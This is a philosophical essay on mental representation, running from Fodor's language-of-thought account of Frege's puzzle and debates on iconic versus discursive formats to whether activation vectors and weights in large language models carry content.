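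Two tokens can be the same symbol without being physically alike. "A" and "a" are the same letter but look quite different, and a computer can hold the same sentence as electric charge in its memory and as magnetised spots on a disk. These count as one sentence because the machine treats them alike. In a brain, the same pattern of firing in two regions might be two different symbols if later processes handle them differently. There is also little reason to expect Lois's neurons to fire in the same pattern as her editor's whenever they both think about dogs. Physical likeness matters only when some mechanism responds to it, which suggests that we should look at what tokens do to decide whether they are the same symbol.

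On this second answer, tokens belong to one type if they have the same role in thinking. Fodor adopts it in *Concepts*, where he says functionally equivalent modes of presentation are identical. But it is unclear how much of a token's role should count. If all of it does, Lois gets a new symbol for Clark each time she learns something about him, because she can then draw new inferences. And no two people would share a symbol, since no two people have exactly the same beliefs.

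Fodor makes this same objection to theories on which a concept's *content* depends on its role in inference. He insists that concepts are public, so he and Aristotle both have the concept FOOD. If everyone had a different concept of water, "Thirsty people seek water" would be true only of the person who said it.

He also rejects the common reply that similar concepts are good enough. Suppose you and a friend agree about George Washington, except that your friend thinks he had false teeth. Your concepts of Washington are similar because you share most of your beliefs about him. This explanation requires that you literally share those beliefs. If they are merely similar too, we haven't explained similarity. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to symbols that we type by role.

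Fodor can reply that only content has to be public. "Thirsty people seek water" is true of people whose thoughts are about water, whatever symbols they use. This reply keeps the generalisation true, but he must give up the claim that people share whole concepts, since his concepts include their symbols. He also cannot say that everyone in Lois's office thinks of Clark in the same way, though that seems to be why they are all fooled.

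Perhaps only a core part of a symbol's role in inference determines its type. Anyone who has the symbol AND will infer P from P AND Q, and making that inference may be enough for having the symbol. Names don't seem to have such a core. Fodor imagines telling you only that Jackson was a painter and that Pollock was a painter. JACKSON and POLLOCK then have the same role in your inferences, yet you can sensibly wonder whether Jackson and Pollock were the same painter. If role in inference determined a symbol's type, you would have only one symbol.

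The two symbols remain distinct because tokens of JACKSON match one another but not tokens of POLLOCK. This distinguishes symbols within one person's mind, but we can't use it to determine which of your symbols is the same as which of your neighbour's. We could add that one symbol is associated with the sound "Jackson" and the other with the sound "Pollock", but this won't help when both symbols are associated with the same sound.

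Typing symbols by what they refer to works well for comparing symbols between people, but it makes SUPERMAN and CLARK the same symbol, so they can't be two different modes of presentation. Reference could still be one of several conditions for two symbols to be of the same type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* attribute to Fodor the view that meaning helps to determine which computational state someone is in, even though the steps of the computation are not sensitive to meaning.

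But adding a condition about reference loses some similarities that matter. Suppose Sam and Misha each think I'M ILL, and each goes to bed. Their symbols refer to different men, so one thought could be true while the other is false, but the same explanation applies to why each went to bed. In *Methodological Solipsism* Fodor recommends classifying thoughts in two ways, one purely by form and one partly by meaning. That seems sensible, though it means there is no single answer to whether Sam and Misha have the same thought.

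### Peter and Paderewski

Kripke's Peter believes that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the prime minister are two different men. He has the same English name for both, so no difference in spelling or sound can explain why his answers about Paderewski's musical talent conflict. In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor answers that Peter has two names in Mentalese, the language of thought. This answer required no addition to Fodor's theory. According to *Lot 2* (2009), a review in *Philosophical Psychology*, the book leaves intact his original thesis that mental states are relations to structured mental representations.

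The answer fits Peter's behaviour. If he stores HAD MUSICAL TALENT with one symbol and its negation with the other, he can be sincere both times without noticing a conflict. It also gives Frege's test two sentences to compare in Mentalese, though not in English.

But we cannot observe these sentences. We infer that Peter has two symbols because he treats one man as two, and then use the symbols to explain why he does. This inference has some value, since scientists often infer a hidden mechanism from its effects, but the explanation would be stronger with independent evidence of the symbols. A psychologist might test whether reminding Peter of the concert makes it easier for him to recall facts about the politician. If it helped him as much as it helps someone who knows that the musician and the politician are one man, Fodor's answer would look less attractive.

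Fodor's answer also leaves open part of Kripke's question, which was whether Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent. On Fodor's theory of content, both of Peter's symbols contribute only the man, so Peter believes both that content and its negation. This is close to Salmon's verdict on Pierre, but it doesn't settle what an ordinary English report of Peter's beliefs means. *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) goes much further, arguing that most of what Fodor says about Frege's problem in *LOT 2* is mistaken.

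### Origins, files and coordination

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, in *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012), individuate concepts by their origin. People introduced HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS on separate occasions, so these are two concepts, though both refer to Venus. You and your neighbour share a concept if both of yours descend from the same original use, as two copies of a book descend from one manuscript. This requires neither physical likeness nor shared beliefs, so the theory handles publicity far better than typing by role does.

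Sainsbury and Tye's theory has more difficulty with Peter. His two uses of "Paderewski" descend from one source, so he has one concept, which he acquired twice. Sainsbury and Tye accept that he has contradictory beliefs. They add that Peter "falsely believes that he does not believe that Paderewski has musical talent" (p. 137, quoted in *Seven puzzles* (2013), a blog post on their book). This second belief is false because he came to believe at the concert that Paderewski has musical talent, and he has never given that up. *Seven puzzles* criticizes this account as too baroque and as describing Peter's state in our concepts instead of his own. In his own terms, he believes that there are two men called Paderewski.

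Peter may well be wrong about what he believes. But he would buy a ticket if he read that Paderewski was playing tonight, and might stay at home if he read that Paderewski was giving a speech. If he has only one concept of the man, something else has to explain the difference. Sainsbury and Tye can appeal to two separate stores of information in Peter's head. A concept's origin would then determine which public concept he has, and something more like Fodor's symbols would explain what he does.

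In *Mental Files* (2012), François Recanati argues that a mode of presentation is a mental file, a store of information that a thinker gains through some relation to an object, such as seeing it or hearing other people talk about it. The file refers to whatever stands in that relation to the thinker, even if most of the information in it is false. Lois's file on Clark is about Clark even though it includes the false information that he can't fly. This avoids a weakness of the description theory, which implies that someone whose information is badly wrong may be thinking of another person or of nobody.

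Files are useful for thinking about how beliefs change. When Lois learns who Clark is, she can merge her two files, or keep both and link them. But we still need a way to tell whether someone has one file or two. The kind of relation a file is based on doesn't determine this, because Peter could have learned about both the pianist and the politician by hearing people talk. The natural way to count his actual files is to see which pieces of information he is ready to combine without a further premise. The same matching distinguishes JACKSON from POLLOCK. Fodor himself suggests in *LOT 2* that a mental name can serve as the label on a file, so his theory and Recanati's have a good deal in common.

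Kit Fine, in *Semantic Relationism* (2007), treats matching as basic. On its own, each of the names "Cicero" and "Tully" contributes only the man. But the two names in "Cicero is Cicero" represent him *as the same*, and the two in "Cicero is Tully" do not. Fine calls this relation coordination and holds that it is part of the meaning of the pair, though not of either name alone. Peter's thoughts at concerts are coordinated with one another, and so are his thoughts about politics, but no thought in one group is coordinated with any in the other. We therefore don't need an ingredient inside each thought to mark it as musical or political.

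Fine's view suits painters you know only by name, since JACKSON and POLLOCK then differ only in which other tokens each is coordinated with. But a single thought can send Lois to the window, and to explain this a relationist has to say which of her other thoughts it is coordinated with. This raises the question of what in her brain makes two thoughts coordinated. A repeated symbol or a shared file would make them coordinated, so Fine's theory could describe the pattern that Fodor's mechanism produces. A relationist can accept the mechanism and still hold that being the symbol CLARK consists only in matching some tokens and not others.

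### Different symbols, same format

SUPERMAN and CLARK differ in form, which here means the features that processes in Lois's head respond to, but they have the same vehicle format. Both are words of one mental language, fit into the same places in mental sentences, and follow the same rules. A difference in vehicle format always involves some difference in form, since a system has to handle maps and sentences differently. But two symbols can differ in form without differing in format, and all of Lois's behaviour follows from such a difference.

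Even if Fodor is right that symbols are modes of presentation, it does not follow that vehicle format individuates thoughts, let alone their contents. On his 1998 theory, a word-like symbol and a picture-like one would both mean *water* if water reliably caused tokens of each in the way that fixes content. This may not hold for complex representations, because Fodor holds that they get their contents from their parts, and pictures and sentences may not have the same kind of parts.

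The formality condition also doesn't require symbols to be word-like. Fodor remarked in 1980 that rotating a mental image would count as a formal operation, even though an image has no obvious syntax. Lois could have two mental pictures of one man without realizing that they show the same person, and so make the same mistake she makes with two word-like symbols.

McGinn describes perceptual cases that resemble Peter's. In one, an animal sees a predator, which looks dangerous, and also sees the predator's reflection in water, where it looks harmless and seems to be drowning. The animal may have no beliefs in the full sense, and it would be a stretch to credit it with two names in a mental language. But two visual representations that it fails to connect could explain why it backs away from the predator and ignores the reflection. McGinn also imagines an object that looks square but feels oval.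 Sight and touch may well use different formats, but that difference needn't be the source of the conflict, since the animal has a similar conflict within sight alone.

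## What is a representational format, and does it affect content?

An animal that sees an object as square and feels it as oval may plausibly be using one format for sight and another for touch. Nobody has found an actual picture in an animal's head, so we first need to explain what a picture-like format there would be. From here on, "format" always means vehicle format.

A good account of format should cover the sentence "The library is north of the station", a street map of the town, and a thermometer with a column of coloured alcohol. Most people would say that these differ in format. Philosophers explain the difference in competing ways, and some deny that the map and the thermometer differ in any deep way.

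### Parts of pictures and parts of sentences

Fodor distinguished pictures from sentences by what he called the picture principle. As Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani explain it, any part of a picture depicts part of what the whole picture depicts. The left half of the street map, for example, is still a map of the western half of town. A sentence has what Fodor calls a canonical decomposition, meaning that only some ways of dividing it produce meaningful units. "The station" is a unit of our sentence, but "north of the" is not, and neither piece depicts part of the scene.

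Another difference, according to Quilty-Dunn's *Perceptual Pluralism*, is that one part of a picture represents several properties at once. In a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt, the patch that shows his collar also shows the collar's position, shape and shade, whereas the word "checkered" stands for a pattern and leaves out everything else about the shirt. Quilty-Dunn calls picture-like representations iconic and language-like ones discursive. He does not offer these features as definitions, because he thinks research on perception will have to establish what mental icons are.

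The thermometer fits Fodor's picture principle badly. A column 20 millimetres high might represent 20 degrees. Its lower half is 10 millimetres high, but 20 degrees isn't made up of two lots of 10 degrees. Combining two cups of water at 10 degrees doesn't give you water at 20 degrees. So by Fodor's principle the thermometer isn't an icon, but it is hardly a sentence either. Maley, in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, argues that we need to distinguish extensive magnitudes, such as length, from intensive ones, such as temperature, to say when an analogue representation has parts.

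### Rules that connect vehicles with contents

Suppose you have to tell a friend how many gallons of water are in a tank, from 0 to 4, using only a dial with five settings. You could agree that 0° means 0 gallons, 45° means 1, 90° means 2, and so on. Or you could roll a die to pair settings with volumes, so that 90° might mean the tank is empty and 0° might mean it is full. Both systems use the same settings and volumes. Greenberg (2022) uses this example in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* to argue that iconic and symbolic representation differ in the rule that assigns contents to signs.

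Greenberg writes ⟦S⟧ for the content of a sign S. The two kinds of rule then look like this:

- Iconic: for any S, ⟦S⟧ = the C such that R(S, C)
- Symbolic: ⟦S₁⟧ = C₁, ⟦S₂⟧ = C₂, ⟦S₃⟧ = C₃, and so on

An iconic rule covers every sign in one clause, and R is a natural mathematical relation between the sign's form and its content. On the orderly dial, R is multiplication of the angle by 1/45. A symbolic rule is a list we have to learn item by item. Someone who knows what 0° and 45° mean on the orderly dial can work out what 90° means, but on the random dial she would have to look it up.

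The words of our sentence get their meanings from a list. Greenberg argues that the rules of grammar also form a list, since one clause gives the meaning of joining a name to a predicate, another gives the meaning of putting "not" in front of a sentence, and so on. On the map, the little cross gets its meaning, a church, from a list, but a single rule of geometrical projection covers the positions of all the marks. The thermometer also has a single rule, which maps height to temperature, so Greenberg counts it as iconic even though it fails the picture principle.

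Greenberg avoids the word "format" because his distinction concerns rules, not the structure of signs. Other philosophers distinguish formats by the function that maps vehicles to contents. On their view, the two dials differ in format even though they look identical.

On Maley's account, a representation is analogue if one of its magnitudes, such as the height of the column in a thermometer, represents another magnitude and is a monotonic function of it. As the temperature rises, the column may stay still for a moment but never falls. The column is taller when it represents 34 degrees than when it represents 33, but "34" on a digital display is no taller than "33".

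Analogue vehicles can vary in steps, as the second hand of a ticking watch does. Maley therefore requires only a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves order but can take several values to one. If a thermometer's column moves in whole-degree steps, the temperature can rise by half a degree without moving the column, but whenever the column rises, the temperature has risen. *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* extends Maley's account to representations in which several magnitudes vary, so that maps and photographs count as analogue too and are, on Maley's account, much the same kind of representation as a thermometer.

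### What a system can do with its vehicles

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define formats by the operations a system can carry out on its vehicles. A vehicle's inner constraints are the limits on the values it can take. Its outer constraints are the ways its value limits the values of other vehicles. They compare vehicles to action figures. The cheapest ones don't move at all, and on some others, moving one leg makes the other leg move too. You could sort these toys by which parts move, where they can stop and which ones move together.

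By this standard, the thermometer has one moving part, which can stop at many heights. Each position in the sentence takes a word from a finite stock, and replacing "station" with "church" leaves the other words unchanged. On the map, moving the library changes its distance from everything else at once. All of this depends on the user. For a machine that reads only the alphabetical index printed on the back, the map is a list.

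Research on baboons shows why psychologists might want to know about operations. Female baboons keep track of rank both between and within families, in troops that can have dozens of members. When a family rises, its members' ranks relative to many other baboons change together. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggested that baboons represent rank in something like a tree diagram, where moving one branch makes all these changes. If baboons represented rank in sentences, they would have to update each pair separately. A sentence-like code would also make it puzzling that baboons show so little of the same flexibility in other tasks.

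Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani agree that operations matter, but they distrust comparisons with diagrams and maps. Their example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Researchers often call the system a cognitive map. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, but neighbouring cells don't represent neighbouring places. The system's format is a partly connected array with probabilistic connections, unlike the format of any paper map. There is also evidence that the system represents "distances" between concepts.

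The main difficulty with this account is that it has no standard for how different two sets of constraints must be to count as two formats. It calls for a grouping that is neither too coarse nor too fine, guided by the needs of research. That is reasonable, but it means the number of formats in a mind may depend partly on what a scientist is trying to explain.

| Proposal | Sentence | Map | Thermometer |
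|---|---|---|---|
| Parts represent parts of the scene | No | Yes | No |
| A single natural relation gives the content | No | For positions, but not for conventional marks | Yes |
| A magnitude varies with what it represents | No | Yes, in several dimensions | Yes, in one dimension |
| Operations on the vehicle | Replace one word and keep the rest | Move one mark and change many distances | Raise or lower one value |

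### Turning and scanning mental images

We have to infer the format of a mental representation from what people do, because we can't look at it as we can look at a street map. Much of the best-known evidence is about how long people take to do a task.

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed a solid object made of ten cubes in a chain with several right-angled bends. The participants had to decide whether each pair showed the same object from different angles or two mirror-image objects. When the objects were the same, response time rose linearly with the angle between the two views, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°. This suggests that the participants were turning one object in their minds at roughly 60° per second. If they had been comparing lists of features, such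 as "three cubes, then a left turn", there would be no obvious reason for the angle to matter.

Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser ran the map-scanning experiment in 1978. Participants memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a tree and a well. The 21 pairs of landmarks were all different distances apart. Participants then pictured the map, concentrated on one landmark, and heard the name of another. If the named landmark was on the map, they imagined a black speck moving to it in a straight line and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The time again increased linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97. Kosslyn proposed that a mental image has parts for the places between landmarks, and that scanning further takes longer because it passes through more of them.

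The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the participants' tacit knowledge could explain the result. Everyone knows that it takes longer to look across a greater distance. If an experimenter asks you to scan from the hut to the well, you will probably take this as a request to imitate looking at a real map, and you can do this by taking the appropriate amount of time. You could do it whether your memory of the island was a picture or a list.

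Pylyshyn supported this by changing the task. In one version, participants still pictured the map and focused on one place, but then had to say in which direction a second place lay. The distance between the two places no longer affected how long they took. If the medium of the image forces people to cross the space in between, longer distances should have slowed them down here too.

Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker replied in 1982 with an experiment in which nobody mentioned images or scanning. As Quilty-Dunn describes it, participants saw four dots, the dots disappeared, and an arrow appeared. They had to say whether the arrow pointed at a place where one of the dots had been. The further the arrow was from the dot, the longer they took. This is hard to explain as obedience to an instruction to scan, since none was given. Pylyshyn later suggested that people in experiments of this kind may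 be moving their attention across the real surface they are looking at. If so, the spatial properties belong to the screen rather than to a mental image.

Shepard and Metzler's result doesn't depend on an instruction to imitate anything either. Pylyshyn objected to it on different grounds. He found that the apparent speed of rotation varied with the figure and with how natural a part of the figure people had to match, which would be odd if they rotated the whole image as one piece.

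Defenders of mental images also cite evidence from neuroscience. Visual imagery involves areas of the cortex whose layout corresponds to that of the visual field, and Quilty-Dunn cites evidence that imagery and vision compete for resources. This is good evidence that imagery and vision share vehicles. It is less clear that the layout of the cells explains anything about the images, because place cells represent space without being arranged to match it.

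In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson pointed out a more general limitation of reaction times. We can't predict timing from a format without a theory of the processes that use it, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose a computer stores the island as a list of coordinates, with the hut at (2, 7) and the well at (9, 3). A program that changes the first pair of numbers into the second in small steps will take longer over longer distances. If the computer instead stores the island as a grid of cells, a program can go from the hut to the well without visiting the cells in between.

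So the timing data are good evidence that people often pass through intermediate states, but not that those states are parts of a picture. The data can still rule out particular combinations of format and process, such as a feature list that people check without regard to angle. A theory also deserves some credit if it predicts the straight line without extra assumptions. Quilty-Dunn adds that iconic theories have led to most of the exciting discoveries about imagery, while their critics have been on the defensive. That gives psychologists a reason to keep using iconic theories, but it is indirect evidence about format.

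### Does vision use more than one format?

Some evidence for icons comes from how much people can store. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people nine letters in three rows. They could name only three or four. But if he cued one row just after the letters had vanished, they could name nearly all the letters in that row, whichever it was. For a moment they must have had information about nearly all nine. Clarke explains in *Beyond the Icon* why some psychologists take this as a sign of icons. A photograph of a whole philosophy department can be the same size as a photograph of one philosopher, but a list needs a new entry for each person.

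A 2001 study by Dan Ariely supports the same conclusion. He showed people up to 16 circles of various sizes, followed by a test circle. The closer the test circle was to the average size, the more likely they were to say it had been in the set, whether or not it had. They could also judge better than chance whether it was bigger or smaller than the average, but they couldn't tell members of the set from other circles. They should have been able to if they had kept a separate record of each circle.

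Quilty-Dunn accepts that vision produces icons but argues that it also produces discursive representations, a view he calls perceptual pluralism. Part of his evidence comes from experiments on object tracking. About eight identical shapes appear on a screen, and around four of them flash. All the shapes then move about, and people try to keep track of the ones that flashed. They are good at following three or four, even when the shapes pass behind barriers, but they often fail to notice when a shape they are following changes colour or form. Quilty-Dunn infers that one symbol stands for the object and others for its features, because the symbol for the object can survive when the symbols for its features change or disappear.

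Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, describe a rival explanation by Andrew Rubner and Vernazzani. The visual system may re-identify an object as long as at least one of the properties it was using stays the same. If a shape changes from red to green but continues along the same path, the system can still track it by its path. Tracking would then fail only if every relevant property changed at once, which rarely happens. This explains the results without any symbol that works like the word "this", so tracking alone is weak evidence for a discursive format.

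The experiments on object files, which are stored records of particular objects, are harder to explain in this way. Two shapes on a screen each briefly contain a letter, word or picture. The shapes go blank and move, and then something appears in one of them. People recognise it faster if a match for it appeared earlier in the *same* shape. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found this advantage when "bread" was followed by "BREAD" and, in a later study, when the word "apple" was followed by a picture of an apple. Kerry Jordan and colleagues also found it for sounds. After seeing a telephone in one shape and a cat in the other, people were faster to match a meow if it came from the side the cat's shape had moved to.

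The word "apple" doesn't look like an apple, so what the visual system stores with the shape can't just be an image of what was there. Gordon and Irwin found that seeing "doctor" in a shape sped up responses to "nurse" wherever "nurse" appeared, with no extra benefit in the same shape. This is evidence against the idea that the word merely calls up an associated picture, which should have given "nurse" an advantage in that shape.

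Another objection, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that these experiments test visual working memory, which comes after perception. Quilty-Dunn answers with a study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues in which two shapes met and could have either bounced off or passed through each other. The participants judged that the shapes had passed through, but their response times followed the pattern for bouncing. If judgement had produced the object files, they should have matched what the participants judged.

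This makes a good case that vision stores some categories separately from appearances, but a weaker case that the visual system contains sentences. A printed form with boxes for "kind", "colour" and "position" also stores these separately, but it can't be used to express "not" or "if". The form still passes Quilty-Dunn's test for a discursive format, which is whether a representation divides into separate parts that can be recombined.

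### Analogue without being picture-like

Clarke marks off perception differently, proposing that its representations are analogue and that icons are only one kind of analogue representation. His main example is our approximate sense of number.

When people compare the sizes of two groups without counting, their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. Someone who can reliably tell 7 dots from 8 will do about as well with 35 and 40, but worse with 40 and 45. Six-month-old infants need a ratio of about 1:2. This pattern is known as Weber's law, and an analogue format could explain it. Suppose the brain represents number with something like a line, adding a segment between 2 and 3 centimetres long for each item. A line for one item is 2 to 3 centimetres long and a line for two is 4 to 6, so nobody could confuse them. But a line for three is 6 to 9 and a line for four is 8 to 12, so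 a line of 8.5 centimetres could mean either.

The psychologist Susan Carey concluded that these representations are iconic, because part of a line that represents three is a line that represents two. Clarke replies that the explanation doesn't depend on the parts. Someone could count coconuts by removing a cupful of water from a full barrel for each one. The cupfuls vary a little, so errors can build up much as they do with the line. But half of the remaining water would represent *more* coconuts than all of it does, so the barrel is analogue yet violates the picture principle.

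Clarke also points out that, in the brain region that seems to handle approximate number, single neurons respond most to a particular number, such as five, and less to nearby numbers. When the neurons for ten fire, the neurons for smaller numbers need not fire, so the representation of ten doesn't seem to contain representations of its parts. Rats that had learned to respond to a certain number of tones immediately responded to the same number of flashes, which suggests that their representation of number isn't tied to an image or a sound.

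These findings count against Carey's view, but they also raise a question for Clarke. A neuron that responds most to five does not keep firing faster as the number grows. If such neurons are the vehicles, it isn't obvious which magnitude in the brain rises or falls steadily with number, as an analogue representation requires. Since the line and the barrel produce similar errors, we can't tell from people's errors which of the two we have.

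To explain object tracking, Clarke suggests that the visual system picks out objects by their locations, which it may represent in an analogue format. That may be right about locations, but it doesn't explain how the word "apple" helps people recognise a picture of one. Clarke notes that other philosophers think those results arise after perception. Mitroff's experiment makes that reply less convincing, so Quilty-Dunn's pluralism is better supported on this point.

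### What a format can leave out of reach

The claim that mental content depends on format could mean two things. The weak claim is that a format limits which contents its vehicles can carry. The strong claim is that vehicles with different formats can't have the same content.

One reason to accept the weak claim is that pictures have to be specific where sentences don't. I can write that there is a line on the wall without saying how long it is, but if I draw the line, I have to give it some length, shape and orientation. Pictures can still leave some things open. A black-and-white photograph doesn't specify the colour of a shirt, and a stick figure doesn't specify whether its subject is wearing one. But it is hard for a picture to represent something as having a shape without representing a particular shape.

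Fodor also held that icons can't express negative, hypothetical or general claims, which is too strong if diagrams count as icons, as they do for Greenberg. If one circle stands for cats and another for blue things, drawing them apart expresses that no cats are blue, which is both negative and general. Greenberg points out that logical diagrams of this kind are provably equivalent in expressive power to sentences in a restricted formal language. A blank area on a map can likewise convey that there is no street there.

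But the circles can't express that *either* all cats are blue *or* none are. To draw the two circles, you must put one inside the other, keep them apart or let them overlap, and whichever you choose commits you to something the claim doesn't. You would have to draw two diagrams and add some sign for "or". A sentence can express the claim without settling which is true, because the arrangement of its words doesn't have to match any arrangement of cats.

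Infants' sense of number is a psychological example. As Clarke explains, an infant who needs a ratio of 1:2 to tell two groups apart can represent a group of about 5 as smaller than one of about 10, and a group of about 7 as smaller than one of about 14. But she can't represent the group of 5 as smaller than the group of 7. In a language, anyone who could say the first two things would have the words to say the third. The infant's limit comes partly from noise. A more precise analogue system could distinguish 5 from 7, but it would still fail at some closer ratio.

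The weak claim is therefore well supported, but we have to check in each case that the format is responsible. For example, a glass thermometer can't express "it is not 20 degrees" because it has no sign for "not". A digital thermometer can't express it either, for the same reason, so the analogue format isn't responsible.

### Can the same content survive a change of format?

Suppose a map shows the station, the library and the church as dots, with a scale, an arrow pointing north, and a note that each position is accurate to within ten metres. A list gives the same three positions as coordinates, with the same margin of error. The map and the list are accurate for exactly the same layouts of the town. So if content is just accuracy conditions, they have the same content and the strong claim is false. The two friends who gave a visitor a map and written directions could have given her the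 same content, though they would have had to take more care than people usually do.

A defender of the strong claim could say that content is more fine-grained than accuracy conditions. The visitor might see from the map that the church lies between the other two buildings and not realise that this follows from the list. By Frege's test, the map and the list would then differ in mode of presentation. But the same thing can happen with two lists, one giving distances and directions from the station and the other from the library. The lists have the same format, so a difference in format can't explain the visitor's difficulty in comparing them.

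A square resting on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond. Vision can therefore present the same shape in two ways without a second format.

A change of format can also leave the presentation much the same. Someone who reads clock faces and digital displays with equal ease sees a dial and a display that both show a quarter past three. If she trusts both clocks, she can't sensibly accept the time on the dial and doubt the time on the display. A defender of the view that content depends on format might reply that she very quickly infers one from the other. The defender would then need a test more sensitive than Frege's to show that the contents differ.

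The experiments on object files also suggest that some content carries over between formats. People match the printed word "apple" with a picture of an apple, so the visual system must get something in common from both, even though their formats on the screen differ. This doesn't show that the word and the picture have the *same* content, since the picture also shows a particular colour and shape.

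Many philosophers have found a better argument for the strong claim in perception. Gareth Evans asked in 1982 whether we really have as many concepts of colour as there are shades that we can tell apart. It seems that we don't. The argument then runs as follows:

1. You can see that a wall is a certain exact shade of red without having a concept of that shade.
2. You can't believe that the wall is that shade without having a concept of it.
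3. So perception has a different kind of content from belief, a nonconceptual kind.

If perception is iconic and belief is discursive, this difference in format would explain why their contents differ. Icons can vary by tiny steps in colour, while a discursive system needs a separate symbol for each shade it distinguishes.

John McDowell challenged the first step by pointing out that you can form the concept *that shade* while looking at the wall. Critics have replied that people can't recognise most shades a few moments later, and it is doubtful that you have a concept of a shade you can't recognise again.

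Even if the first two steps are true, the third doesn't follow. Richard Kimberly Heck, in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000), distinguished nonconceptual states from nonconceptual content. A state is nonconceptual if you can be in it without having the concepts needed to say what it represents. The argument from shades supports the claim that perception is nonconceptual in this sense. But seeing the wall and believing something about it could still have the same content, even if only believing requires concepts. Heck thinks perception does have a different kind of content, but this needs a separate argument.

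Even if somebody supplied that argument, it would show only that perceptual content differs in kind from the content of belief. We would still need to show that format explains the difference, because perception and belief also differ in what causes them and in how they guide action, and either of these might explain it instead.

We could make the strong claim true by definition, without any of this evidence. John Haugeland sorted formats by the kinds of content they represent. If we define formats that way, two vehicles with the same content automatically have the same format. But then the map and the list of coordinates, which have the same accuracy conditions, may also have the same format, and we would need another word for the difference between them.

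## What in a neural network could carry content?

People made the map and the list of coordinates to show where three buildings are, so both clearly have content. It is less clear whether the numbers inside a neural network do, because nobody wrote them down to convey anything, and engineers can explain how the network computes with them without saying what they are about. So before we can ask about the format of a network's representations, we need to know whether it has any. Most of the debate is about large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, especially those that learn from text alone.

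### From words to vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a transformer continues the words "The cat sat on the". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The lists then pass through many layers, each with two steps. In the first step, called attention, each token's list takes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" may come to reflect that a cat is the one sitting. In the second, a small network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to every possible next token, such as "mat" or "banana".

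The list that a token has at one point in this process is an activation vector. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

- after attention, x₁ = x₀ + a
- after the small network, x₂ = x₁ + m

Here x₀ is the vector that enters the layer, and a and m are what the two steps compute. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only three and "cat" began as (2, 0, 1). If the first layer adds (0, 3, 0) and then (0, 0, 1), the next layer receives (2, 3, 2) and can still use the 2 in the first position, which neither step changed.

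Activation vectors last only while the model processes a text, but the weights, which determine what each layer adds, stay the same from one text to the next. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a vast number of texts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

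### Units, directions, regions and weights

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often talk about "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word can mean something in the network, such as a pattern of activity, or something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern would be a vehicle that represents the bridge.

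The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single unit, which is one position in the activation vector. In early networks for classifying images, some units seemed to respond to red and others to vertical edges. Units in larger networks rarely correspond so neatly to one feature, and many researchers now look for directions in activation space. A direction can combine thousands of units, just as north-east on a map combines north and east. A vector can extend a long way in that direction or hardly at all.

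In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) describes a well-known example in which researchers trained a second network to rewrite the vectors of the model Claude 3 Sonnet as combinations of 34 million directions, with only about 100 active at a time. One direction became active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But other bridges could activate it too. When Claude itself was used to interpret the 34 million directions, slightly under half seemed to have any interpretation.

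A region of the vector space could also carry content. In simpler language models, the vectors for "country", "town" and "city" lie close together, some way from those for "income", "payment" and "costs". Perhaps the distance between two vectors carries content that neither vector carries alone.

Weights could also carry content. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and they call a judgement you are making now occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower",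 so it is doubtful that the edit changed anything as general as a belief about where the tower is.

There may be no single correct list of a network's vehicles. The method used to find the bridge direction gives more or fewer directions depending on its settings, and one direction can split into several. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one division has to be the true one, and think the best choice depends on what researchers want to explain. This matters for presentation-sensitivity because if a researcher found one direction for Superman with one setting and two with another, the second result might reflect the setting rather than two ways of thinking of him.

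### Reading a vector and changing it

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nothing in the lists described the board or the rules. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activation vectors as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

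The vectors therefore carry information about the board. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this as mutual information, which we can write as

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here R is a state of the network, z is what the state may be about, and H measures uncertainty. If a square is equally likely to be black or white, H(z) is 1 bit. If R always settles the colour, no uncertainty remains, so R carries 1 bit about it. If both colours are still equally likely given R, it carries 0 bits. Dretske required certainty based on laws, but Yetman counts any amount above zero as information.

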